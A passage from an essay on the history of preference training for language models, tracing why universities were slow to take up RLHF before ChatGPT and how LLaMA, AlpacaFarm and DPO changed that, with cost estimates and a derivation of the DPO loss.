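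T5's LAMBADA score is hard to compare because T5 learned to fill gaps in a text rather than continue it. Flan-T5 is T5 trained further on a large collection of tasks with written instructions. Google reported scores of 52% for the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 and 44% for the largest GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

By mid-2021, GPT-J had caught up with the GPT-3 model of similar size on LAMBADA. Meta's 175-billion-parameter OPT, which was close to the largest GPT-3, came out a year later, but Meta gave it only to researchers who applied, and hardly any of them could have trained it. Even training GPT-J would barely have fitted in the 256 gigabytes of GPU memory on a server with eight of the larger V100s.

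Havrilla and colleagues later cut the memory needed for GPT-J by up to 75%. They shared frozen layers between networks, as in the trlX summarizer, and used LoRA, a 2021 technique that trains small additions to a network and leaves the original parameters unchanged. They credit the layer-sharing to a DeepMind paper from September 2022, so a university group that started in April would have had to work it out for itself.

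### Does preference training need a capable model?

If preference training was worth the effort only once a base model was capable enough, that would explain the early neglect of RLHF. Researchers would have been right to wait, and the arrival of better models would account for most of what followed.

There is a simple reason to expect such a threshold. Suppose a model gives a good answer with probability q and a bad one otherwise. Two of its answers differ in quality with probability

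2 × q × (1 − q)

If 1% of a model's answers are good, only about 200 of 10,000 comparisons between its answers will be between a good answer and a bad one. In the rest, labelers nearly always choose between two bad answers. If 30% are good, 4,200 of the 10,000 comparisons are informative. Anthropic's dataset partly solved this problem because its replies came from a strong model. But the reinforcement learning step still requires the group's own model to write a good answer sometimes.

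Experiments with small models show that task difficulty matters as well as model size. Ramamurthy and colleagues, who defended reinforcement learning for language with a library and benchmark released in October 2022, used models with roughly 120 million to 220 million parameters. Reinforcement learning tended to beat ordinary fine-tuning on tasks that the model could already do passably before either kind of training, such as continuing a film review. It did worse on tasks where the model started out very poor, such as describing the contents of a table. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning usually worked best.

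Reinforcement learning from human feedback seems to make even small models' replies more appealing to people. In Anthropic's experiments, it improved even models less than a fiftieth the size of the largest, as judged by crowdworkers. Havrilla and colleagues trained open models with 160 million to 20 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness data. At every size, people preferred the PPO-trained model to one with ordinary fine-tuning at least 60% of the time. Each comparison was between models of the same size, however, so a reply from the 160-million-parameter model could be better than the alternative and still be useless.

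Benchmarks give a less favourable picture. These are averages of the scores that Havrilla and colleagues reported on six public tests:

| Parameters | Before training | After fine-tuning and PPO | After PPO without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 23.0% | 22.5% | not feasible |
| 1.4 billion | 32.5% | 28.9% | not feasible |
| 6.9 billion | 40.7% | 33.7% | 41.9% |
| 20 billion | 48.5% | 38.3% | 46.8% |

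With fine-tuning, the larger models lost the most, the opposite of Anthropic's pattern. Havrilla and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning, because without it the 6.9-billion-parameter model gained slightly and the largest lost much less. The smaller models needed fine-tuning, since PPO alone failed to raise their rewards. This version of the method seems to have a threshold between 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, lower than Anthropic's figure of 10 billion.

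Labelers preferred the smallest InstructGPT, which started from a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, to the largest GPT-3. GPT-J beat that starting model on LAMBADA by about six points, so GPT-J was probably good enough for RLHF to turn it into something people wanted. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also had customers' prompts, answers written by labelers and a 6-billion-parameter reward model. LAMBADA, which measures how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, is also a narrow test of a model that has to write whole answers.

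The threshold argument is therefore strong for 2019 and 2020, when GPT-2 and T5 were the main open choices, but weak for 2022. Christiano's remark that follow-up work had gone badly even with GPT-3 does not strengthen it, because he was referring to debate and methods that break a task into smaller parts, which require a much more capable model than RLHF does.

### What university groups did from April to November 2022

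No university-led paper from these months seems to have trained a model on Anthropic's comparisons, though academics were working on closely related problems.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, by a New York University group, tested its method on offensive words and also used it to teach GPT-3 to summarize Reddit posts, with written comments on only 100 of InstructGPT's summaries. Evaluators preferred the results to human-written summaries 51% of the time, with a margin of error of about five points. The figure was 44% for a model fine-tuned on InstructGPT's unrevised summaries. OpenAI supplied access and credits through a programme for academics, and Open Philanthropy helped fund the research.

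In May, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published *Quark*, an alternative to PPO, which they used to train GPT-2 to write less toxic text. Their program generates many texts, scores them and sorts them into five equal groups, from worst to best. It then trains the model, with a KL penalty, to write each text after its group's label. To get good text, the user supplies the best group's label. The method needs no value network and avoids many of PPO's sensitive settings.

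The Quark team ran PPO for comparison. With 25 attempts at each prompt, the original GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic text for 52% of prompts, the PPO model for 4.4% and the Quark model for 3.5%. On the main set of prompts, human judges saw no difference in toxicity between the PPO and Quark models. The team had read the InstructGPT paper and could run PPO on a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, but it took its rewards from existing classifiers and used people only to evaluate the results.

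Anthropic's dataset would have suited a method from Berkeley even better. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, argued in June that ordinary reinforcement learning was too complicated for language and could require expensive human interaction. Their method, ILQL, learns from stored text with a reward attached, so the model does not have to generate anything during training. It estimates Q, the total reward to expect if a particular word comes next, and V, the reward to expect from the text so far. When the model writes, the program changes the probability of each next word a after the text h:

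new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β [Q(h, a) − V(h)])

Here β sets the strength of the change. With β = 4, a word expected to raise the reward by 0.5 gets e² ≈ 7.4 times its old weight. Snell and colleagues used the small GPT-2 and tested the method on Wordle, dialogue, and comments labelled for toxicity.

They did not use Anthropic's comparisons, but Havrilla and colleagues later did, giving each preferred reply a reward of 1 and each rejected reply −1, so they needed no reward model. The results were nearly as good as PPO's. With LoRA, a 6.9-billion-parameter model reached its highest reward after 58 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about two-thirds of a GPU-day. Without LoRA it took a little over three GPU-days. From June 2022, then, a university group had the data, an open model and a published method that together made a run possible with little compute, but it would have had to combine them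 itself.

Two papers from October came closer to RLHF. *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied preferences and reinforcement learning to stories. The 2023 version of the paper by Ramamurthy and colleagues reports a small but complete RLHF experiment in which a model had to write a sensible sentence using given words. Three crowdworkers judged each of 417 pairs of sentences, and an 11-billion-parameter T5, the reward model, learned to predict the majority's choice. The researchers then used it to train a 220-million-parameter T5. In a new round of comparisons, people preferred this model's sentences 682 times and those of a model trained on an automatic score 587 times.

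This experiment fits even the narrow definition of RLHF. It shows that academics could run the whole process, including the human judgements, with modest resources. The group may have added it after ChatGPT's launch, so it is uncertain evidence about 2022.

Much of this university work still used GPT-2, although stronger open models existed. GPT-2 needed little compute, and the earlier methods that researchers wanted to beat had used it. Quark, for example, took most of its comparison results from an earlier paper on the same task. With a larger model, the researchers would have had to run all those methods again.

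### CarperAI's plan for an open InstructGPT

By October 2022, CarperAI, a new laboratory within EleutherAI, was trying to supply what outside researchers lacked. It released the first version of trlX, a library it described as the first public implementation of RLHF for models with billions of parameters. About a week later it announced a plan to train and publish a large model that followed instructions. EleutherAI and a start-up called Multi would train the model, Scale AI and the start-up Humanloop would help collect the human feedback, and Hugging Face would host the result.

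In the announcement, CarperAI said that existing models of this kind were either unavailable or accessible only through a company's service, which limited their value to most academics. It called an open release "crucial" for them. A supply-side explanation predicts both this complaint and the attempt to build a substitute. But some of the partners sold data labelling or help with adapting language models, so they had a commercial reason to say that researchers needed an open model. CarperAI was also speaking largely on behalf of academics, although several of its members worked or studied at universities, including Havrilla at Georgia Tech.

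Know-how was missing too. In *BigModelName* (2022), a public list of open questions about InstructGPT, CarperAI asked how much people preferred the version trained partly on ordinary text, and why OpenAI had given that text a weight of 27.8. The InstructGPT paper gave the weight, but people who wanted to build on the work also needed to know how OpenAI had chosen it. CarperAI started the list on 10 October and last changed it on 8 November, three weeks before ChatGPT came out.

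Havrilla and colleagues later wrote that a lack of open training software and datasets had limited academic work on RLHF. They had built such software, so they had reason to stress the need for it. Their point about datasets is less convincing for 2022, since Anthropic's dataset was already public.

### How much seven quiet months can prove

Only seven and a half months passed between Anthropic's paper and ChatGPT's launch, so the lack of university papers in that time is weak evidence about demand.

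Quark's experiments alone took several months. The team began sending text to its toxicity classifier in January 2022 and was still doing so in May. The New York University group published its short paper in April 2022 and a larger study, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, in March 2023. Those researchers already had a method, funding and access to the models.

Suppose groups started projects with Anthropic's data at a steady rate from the day of its release, and each project took six months to produce a paper. By the launch of ChatGPT, only the groups that had started in the first six weeks, about a fifth of the total, would have finished. If each project took eight months, none would have finished. Conference deadlines left even less time. NeurIPS closed for submissions about five weeks after the release, and the next of the three leading machine learning conferences,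 ICLR, closed in late September.

Groups could therefore have been quite interested in the dataset even if they published no papers. The lack of papers rules out only a rush by groups that already had everything else they needed and could publish within a few months. The dataset did eventually prove useful, and Hugging Face's *Daily Papers* lists research that was still using it in 2025.

### Academics were quick to adopt instruction tuning

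Instruction tuning is a more informative comparison because it used some of the same open models. It is ordinary fine-tuning on many language tasks, each with a written instruction such as "translate this sentence" or "decide whether this review is positive". University researchers were among the first to try it. In April 2021, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues at Berkeley trained models to answer questions about tasks they had not seen, and Swaroop Mishra of Arizona State University and co-authors published a collection of tasks with the instructions originally written for crowdworkers. Google's best-known paper on the technique, which introduced FLAN, came out that September. BigScience followed in October with T0, a version of T5.

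In April 2022, the same month as Anthropic's release, Yizhong Wang at the University of Washington, Mishra and many co-authors published *Super-NaturalInstructions*, with more than 1,600 tasks. They fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter T5 on these, and it beat InstructGPT by more than nine points on their tests. So academics were trying to make models follow instructions, and they were willing to work with large open models that were much smaller than the largest GPT-3. A shortage of base models can't explain why they chose this kind of fine-tuning over RLHF.

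Fine-tuning requires fewer resources than RLHF. By the earlier estimates, it needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter and RLHF needs 40, or 176 gigabytes and 440 gigabytes for the largest T5. Fine-tuning also doesn't require the model to generate text during training, which in PPO can take up to ten times as long as the calculations for an update, according to Havrilla and colleagues. The software for fine-tuning was standard, and researchers could convert existing public datasets instead of hiring people to compare replies.

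Instruction tuning also offered a clearer path to publication than reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wang and colleagues scored their models with ROUGE, so any group could run the same test and try to beat their scores. A high score was enough for a paper, although OpenAI's comparison of InstructGPT with the FLAN and T0 models had shown that it did not mean people would like the answers.

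Academics had helped invent instruction tuning and did not have to wait for a company to show them how it worked, so the speed of uptake is not a fair test. Instruction tuning also offered both lower cost and greater academic reward, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

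## What changed in 2023 and what it shows about the earlier years

University groups took up reinforcement learning from human feedback in large numbers only after ChatGPT, so what changed in 2023 may show what had been missing before. But several things changed at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them mattered. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, academics had a strong reason to care about the method, much better open models to try it on, and a far simpler way to do it.

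### From ChatGPT to the first open models tuned with DPO

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI launched ChatGPT, without weights, ratings or training code.
- February 2023: Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to researchers who applied. According to *LLaMA* (2023), the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3, which was more than ten times its size.
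- 13 March 2023: Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, described how a Stanford group had taught the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions for less than $600.
- May 2023: two more Stanford-led papers came out. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, offered cheap simulated feedback and working code, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO, which trains a model on preference comparisons without reinforcement learning.
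- July 2023: Meta released Llama 2, including chat versions that it had tuned with human feedback.
- October 2023: Hugging Face released Zephyr-beta, which Lambert credits with starting a run of popular models tuned with DPO.
- November 2023: the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 2. Its largest DPO version had 70 billion parameters and, according to Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, used settings copied directly from Zephyr.

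By December, the French company Mistral was using DPO too, as Andrew Ng noted in *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*. Companies were now adopting a university group's method, after years in which few academics had taken up the companies' work on RLHF.

### What ChatGPT did to language researchers

Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former language researchers about these years. EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences, met a week after ChatGPT's launch. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute recalled that everybody at the conference was asking what was left to work on. R. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, said a rival's paper would normally wipe out one project, but ChatGPT had wiped out entire types of research. Liam Dugan, a student at the University of Pennsylvania, said doctoral students who had already started their dissertations had to change direction sharply.

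ChatGPT changed two terms in the earlier rule that a group starts a project when p × R > C. It raised the reward R, because journalists, politicians and investors suddenly wanted to hear from people who understood language models. It also lowered C, which includes the other work a group gives up to start the project. A student whose own project had just become pointless gave up very little by switching to a new one. This effect is easy to miss because it needs no new funding or materials.

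In the interviews, Sam Bowman, then at New York University, also recalled that after GPT-3 came out in 2020, people frowned on papers that were mainly about it, because it was a private product that researchers had to pay to use. Anna Rogers, now at the IT University of Copenhagen, saw such work as "product testing for free". These attitudes would have discouraged academics from studying InstructGPT through OpenAI's paid service, but not from working on open models. At the December 2023 conference, however, Dugan found the halls full of papers on prompting and evaluating language models.

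These are memories from more than a year after the events, and most concern language models in general, which people can prompt or evaluate without a reward model. Nazneen Rajani's recollection does bear directly on training with feedback. Rajani worked at Hugging Face, where researchers had mostly chosen their own topics. A few days after speaking at the 2022 conference, Rajani learned from a manager that the company had fired some of the research team, and that the rest would have to work either on building base models or on turning them into assistants. Although Hugging Face, as a company, could order people to change topic in a way that a university cannot, it did so more than two months before LLaMA was released.

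### One GPU-day and 52,000 borrowed answers

Taori and colleagues trained Alpaca without RLHF. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and had text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with PPO, write 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the results for three hours on eight A100 processors (one GPU-day), which cost less than $100. In a blind test, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

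The test was small and the judges had built one of the two models, so it doesn't show that the models were equally good. The result was still surprising for so little money. Alpaca was trained on answers from an OpenAI model that had been trained with human feedback, so the students got some of the benefit of OpenAI's labelers without hiring any.

Alpaca attracted much more interest than any of the earlier releases. Within three weeks, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), GitHub users had bookmarked its code more than 17,500 times and copied it more than 2,400 times. Each figure was more than 13 times what OpenAI's 2019 code for GPT-2 reached in five and a half years. Alpaca had a better base model and a simpler method, but it was also released when many people wanted a ChatGPT of their own.

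### Simulated judges for language

Several of the same people then turned to preference comparisons. In AlpacaFarm, language models from OpenAI pick the better of two answers, at a cost of about $6 for 1,000 choices. Dubois and colleagues estimated that human choices cost about 50 times as much, or roughly $300 per 1,000. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with people 65% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (66%).

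That simple judge was too consistent for the simulation to properly reproduce how models learn to exploit a reward model. The group therefore created 13 judges from different models and prompts, and reversed a quarter of their choices at random.

To check the simulation, Dubois and colleagues bought 10,000 comparisons from people and ranked the methods on both kinds of data. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA won 44% of comparisons against text-davinci-003, and PPO raised that to 55%. Quark, the 2022 university method that had slightly beaten PPO at making GPT-2 less toxic, did worse than PPO here. Some of what academics had learned from small models and simple tasks evidently did not apply to assistants.

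AlpacaFarm gave language researchers a cheap and instant way to judge their models, which Atari researchers had long had in the game's score. It could compare answers to almost any request, but it depended on commercial models that did not exist in 2020.

### How DPO does without a reward model

DPO starts from a formula that Ziegler and colleagues had already given in 2019. For a given reward r and KL penalty of strength β, the best possible model is

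π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible text. Instead of approaching π* by reinforcement learning, Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for r:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a prediction of people's choices that contains only the two language models. Training the model π to make the real choices probable gives the DPO loss for a comparison in which a person preferred A to B:

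loss = −log σ( β log [π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] − β log [π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)] )

This is the reward model's loss with β times the log ratio in place of the reward. Before training, π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made A 20 times as likely as before and B a twentieth as likely. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the gap between A and B is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is now 65%, and the loss has fallen to 0.44.

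Each update raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, and does so more strongly when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. In the Stanford experiments, a version without that weighting could make the model's text degenerate. Lambert's *Lecture 6* explains that DPO's loss can fall even when the preferred answer is becoming less likely, as long as the rejected one is falling faster, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two.

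The savings are large. These figures use the earlier estimate of 16 bytes per parameter for a network in training and four for a frozen one, with all networks the same size:

| | RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Networks to train after the initial fine-tuning | 3 | 1 |
| Networks in memory during the last step | 4 | 2 |
| Memory per parameter | 40 bytes | 20 bytes |
| Memory for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J | 240 gigabytes | 120 gigabytes |
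| New text that the model must write during training | a million summaries in OpenAI's 2020 work | none |

Because the comparisons never change, a group can calculate the frozen model's probabilities once, store them and delete the model, which reduces memory use to that of ordinary fine-tuning. DPO also skips the slowest part of a PPO run, generating new text.

The simpler engineering probably mattered as much. The core of the loss takes four lines of code in Lambert's lecture, and the rest is standard fine-tuning software. The method has no value network to keep stable and no reward model for the language model to exploit in a separate stage. Many of the small details that had ruined earlier attempts to reproduce OpenAI's work don't arise.

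DPO still needs the comparisons, and it was not quite as easy to use as the paper suggested. Lambert dates its first wide success to autumn 2023, after people had found suitable data and surprisingly low learning rates.

### The obstacles that researchers named

The main university-led projects of 2023 described what had made this work difficult for universities. Taori and colleagues wrote that academic research on instruction-following models had been difficult because no easily accessible model came close to text-davinci-003. They said the two challenges on an academic budget were getting a strong base model and good training examples. Dubois and colleagues named the cost of human data, the lack of trustworthy evaluation, and the absence of reference code. Rafailov and colleagues described RLHF as complex, often unstable, and computationally demanding.

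The fourth statement comes from Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) at Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, published in July, they wrote that the absence of open-source implementations had posed "significant challenges". They also blamed the cost of trial and error and the difficulty of making PPO's four networks work together. In their view, researchers did not dare to go beyond fine-tuning on examples. Their experiments show why, because the reward, the usual measure of progress, kept rising even in runs that people and GPT-4 judged to be going wrong. Reply length and KL divergence were more reliable signs of trouble.

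None of the four groups on this list mentions a lack of interest. This is only weak evidence that lack of interest didn't keep university groups away in the earlier years, because the four wrote after ChatGPT, when they had already decided the topic was worth their time, and people who had no interest in 2020 did not write papers saying so.

Each group also described a problem that its own release would solve. Dubois and colleagues, for example, named three obstacles and released a component for each. The obstacles may still have been real, since people often build a tool because they needed it. But researchers have to use a paper's introduction to persuade reviewers that the work was necessary, which makes it a poor source for a balanced history.

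Some of the complaints also depend on a comparison with text-davinci-003, which came out only days before ChatGPT. No academic in 2021 could have felt held back by the lack of an open model that matched it. GPT-J, which was as good as the GPT-3 model of similar size, had been open since the middle of that year. What people wanted from models had changed by 2023, and Taori's group was right that the open ones were too weak for it.

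The complaint about missing code is more believable, though Zheng and colleagues overstated it, since CarperAI had released trlX nine months earlier. Rafailov's group used trlX and had to normalise the rewards and retune the settings to get better results from PPO. The group also tried a public model trained with PPO on Anthropic's data, but found no prompt or setting that made it better than a 2.8-billion-parameter base model without that training. Code existed, but a newcomer could not rely on it. Branwen's music experiment and the later work of Hugging Face's specialists, neither of which depended on persuading a reviewer, also support this conclusion.

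Cost is harder to judge. The human comparisons in AlpacaFarm cost about $300 per 1,000, or roughly $3,000 in total. A well-funded group can afford that once, but not for every idea a student wants to test, and the simulator was meant for that repeated testing. Zheng and colleagues hired professional annotators to label 39,000 pairs of Chinese answers and used machines with eight A100s each, but they had co-authors at the technology company ByteDance.

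### Three changes in six months

ChatGPT came out in November, LLaMA in February and DPO in May. A typical project takes six months or more, so a paper from December 2023 could owe its existence to any of the three. In principle,

rise in uptake = effect of interest + effect of open weights + effect of cheaper methods + effect of combining them

but history supplies only the total on the left. The last term may be the largest. In the earlier invented example, doubling the chance of success or doubling the reward achieved nothing alone, while doing both started the project.

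The three changes were also connected. OpenAI built its models for customers, and academics then used them to generate Alpaca's training data, label AlpacaFarm's comparisons and judge DPO's summaries. Outside demand had therefore produced part of what academics needed for their research. DPO may have been a response to the new interest in chatbots, and one of its funders was a Stanford seed-grant programme on generative AI for learning. The connection is less clear for LLaMA. Meta had been sharing large models with researchers since OPT in May 2022 and might have released LLaMA anyway, but because of ChatGPT, thousands of people were waiting for it.

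The economists who studied engineered mice could separate the effect of access from that of interest because one kind of mouse had been freely available all along. Preference learning for robots might provide a similar comparison here. LLaMA gave robotics groups little direct help, so an unusual rise in their preference-learning work early in 2023 would point to interest as the cause. No one seems to have counted that work to see whether it rose.

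### Evidence that helps to separate them

The alarm at the December 2022 conference and the reorganisation at Hugging Face show that interest grew before any new weights were released. Alpaca may be another sign of this. It appeared 17 days after LLaMA, and The Stanford Daily reported that the project took less than two months. If it took more than 17 days, the group started between the releases of ChatGPT and LLaMA, which is possible because it didn't need LLaMA to generate the training data. But "less than two months" could also mean two weeks, in which case the group may have started after LLaMA's release.

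Alpaca's timing is also good evidence that weights mattered. "As soon as the LLaMA model came out, the race was on," said Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford. Even after Alpaca, Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of its senior authors, called the base model a key bottleneck. Like the study of engineered mice, LLaMA's release shows what better supply does when interest is already intense. It is much weaker evidence about 2021, when interest was less intense.

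The most revealing experiments are in the DPO paper, because Rafailov and colleagues did not use LLaMA at all:

- For film reviews with a positive tone, they used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 from 2019 and a classifier that simulated the preferences. In 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO earned more reward than PPO for the same KL divergence, even when PPO could see the true reward.
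- For summaries of Reddit posts, they used GPT-J from 2021 and the human comparisons that OpenAI had released in 2020. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. Human volunteers compared the two methods directly and chose DPO's summary 58% of the time.
- For dialogue, they used Anthropic's 2022 comparisons and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, which was new in 2023 but smaller than GPT-J.

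The summarization experiment is close to a test of what a university could have done earlier. The base model had been public for almost two years and the comparisons for more than two, and even ordinary PPO worked. So a lack of open weights or human ratings can't explain why so few academics had trained a summarizer like this in 2021 or 2022.

The group did have some newer help. CarperAI supplied the PPO code and a GPT-J model already fine-tuned on summaries, and a Stanford research centre provided some of the computing. GPT-4 did most of the judging, though volunteers could have done more. The remaining possible explanations for 2021 are a lack of working code, know-how, computing power for PPO or interest, and the experiment cannot distinguish among them.

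Somebody could have discovered DPO in 2020. It combined a formula from 1952 with one that Ziegler and colleagues had published in 2019, and the first experiment needed nothing newer than GPT-2. Yet nobody found it then, including the companies, which would also have saved money. Lambert points out that SLiC-HF, another method of the same family, came slightly before DPO. Two groups found similar shortcuts within weeks of each other after years in which nobody did, most likely because many more people were looking. RLHF may therefore have stayed expensive for as long as it did partly because few people cared, and not purely because of a supply problem. This is a guess, and the algebra looks easier in hindsight.

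The first university groups to take up RLHF did so without DPO. AlpacaFarm's main results and the Fudan work both used PPO, and both came out before anyone had made DPO work well in a general assistant. DPO probably did much more to increase the number of groups. In Lambert's account, many teams were still struggling to reproduce RLHF in May 2023, and most open assistants had learned only from examples. Zephyr and Tülu 2, both trained with DPO, then "opened the floodgates". Even so, Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* argued soon afterwards that data, tools and evaluation limited open projects more than the choice of algorithm. Zephyr and Tülu 2 had both relied on UltraFeedback, a large set of answers rated by GPT-4. A group that discovered DPO in 2020 could have trained a good summarizer, but it would have had no comparable data for a general assistant.

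Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons was about a year old when Rafailov's and Zheng's groups trained on it, an ordinary delay for academic work. OpenAI's summary comparisons had been available for more than two years. Other university groups may have used them sooner, but the data had not improved in the meantime, so the new attention must have had another cause.

### Human data is still scarce

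The growth after 2023 did not depend on a large supply of human ratings, which suggests that academics had not mainly been waiting for one. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the 2026 textbook, that no open model's makers have yet released all their human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it. The largest recent human datasets come from the chip company Nvidia. A commercial contract of around $500,000 counts as small, and suppliers favour customers with big budgets or famous names. Many new teams therefore use AI-generated labels or somebody else's reward model instead of human data.

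The research grew without plentiful human ratings, but this doesn't prove that their scarcity was harmless in 2020, because academics later had a substitute that their predecessors lacked: feedback simulated by models such as GPT-4. Much of what is now called human feedback is simulated. A model trained on GPT-4's choices learns GPT-4's preferences, which can differ from people's. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did unless the prompt also asked about conciseness.

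Academics needed open models that were good enough to learn from comparisons, which is much less demanding than matching the closed models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compared Llama 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on four benchmarks, on a scale where the best result of the period is 100. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7. University research on preferences grew rapidly while the gap was still large.

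The gap has since narrowed considerably. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The gap can look larger on private benchmarks, which developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* estimated it at eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six months on public ones.

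Access to weights is no longer the main limit on what a university can study, but most groups still cannot train the best open models. Raschka lists Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters. Training it even with DPO, at 20 bytes per parameter, would take about 22,000 gigabytes of memory, or 275 processors with 80 gigabytes each. The Fudan group used eight processors of that size at a time.
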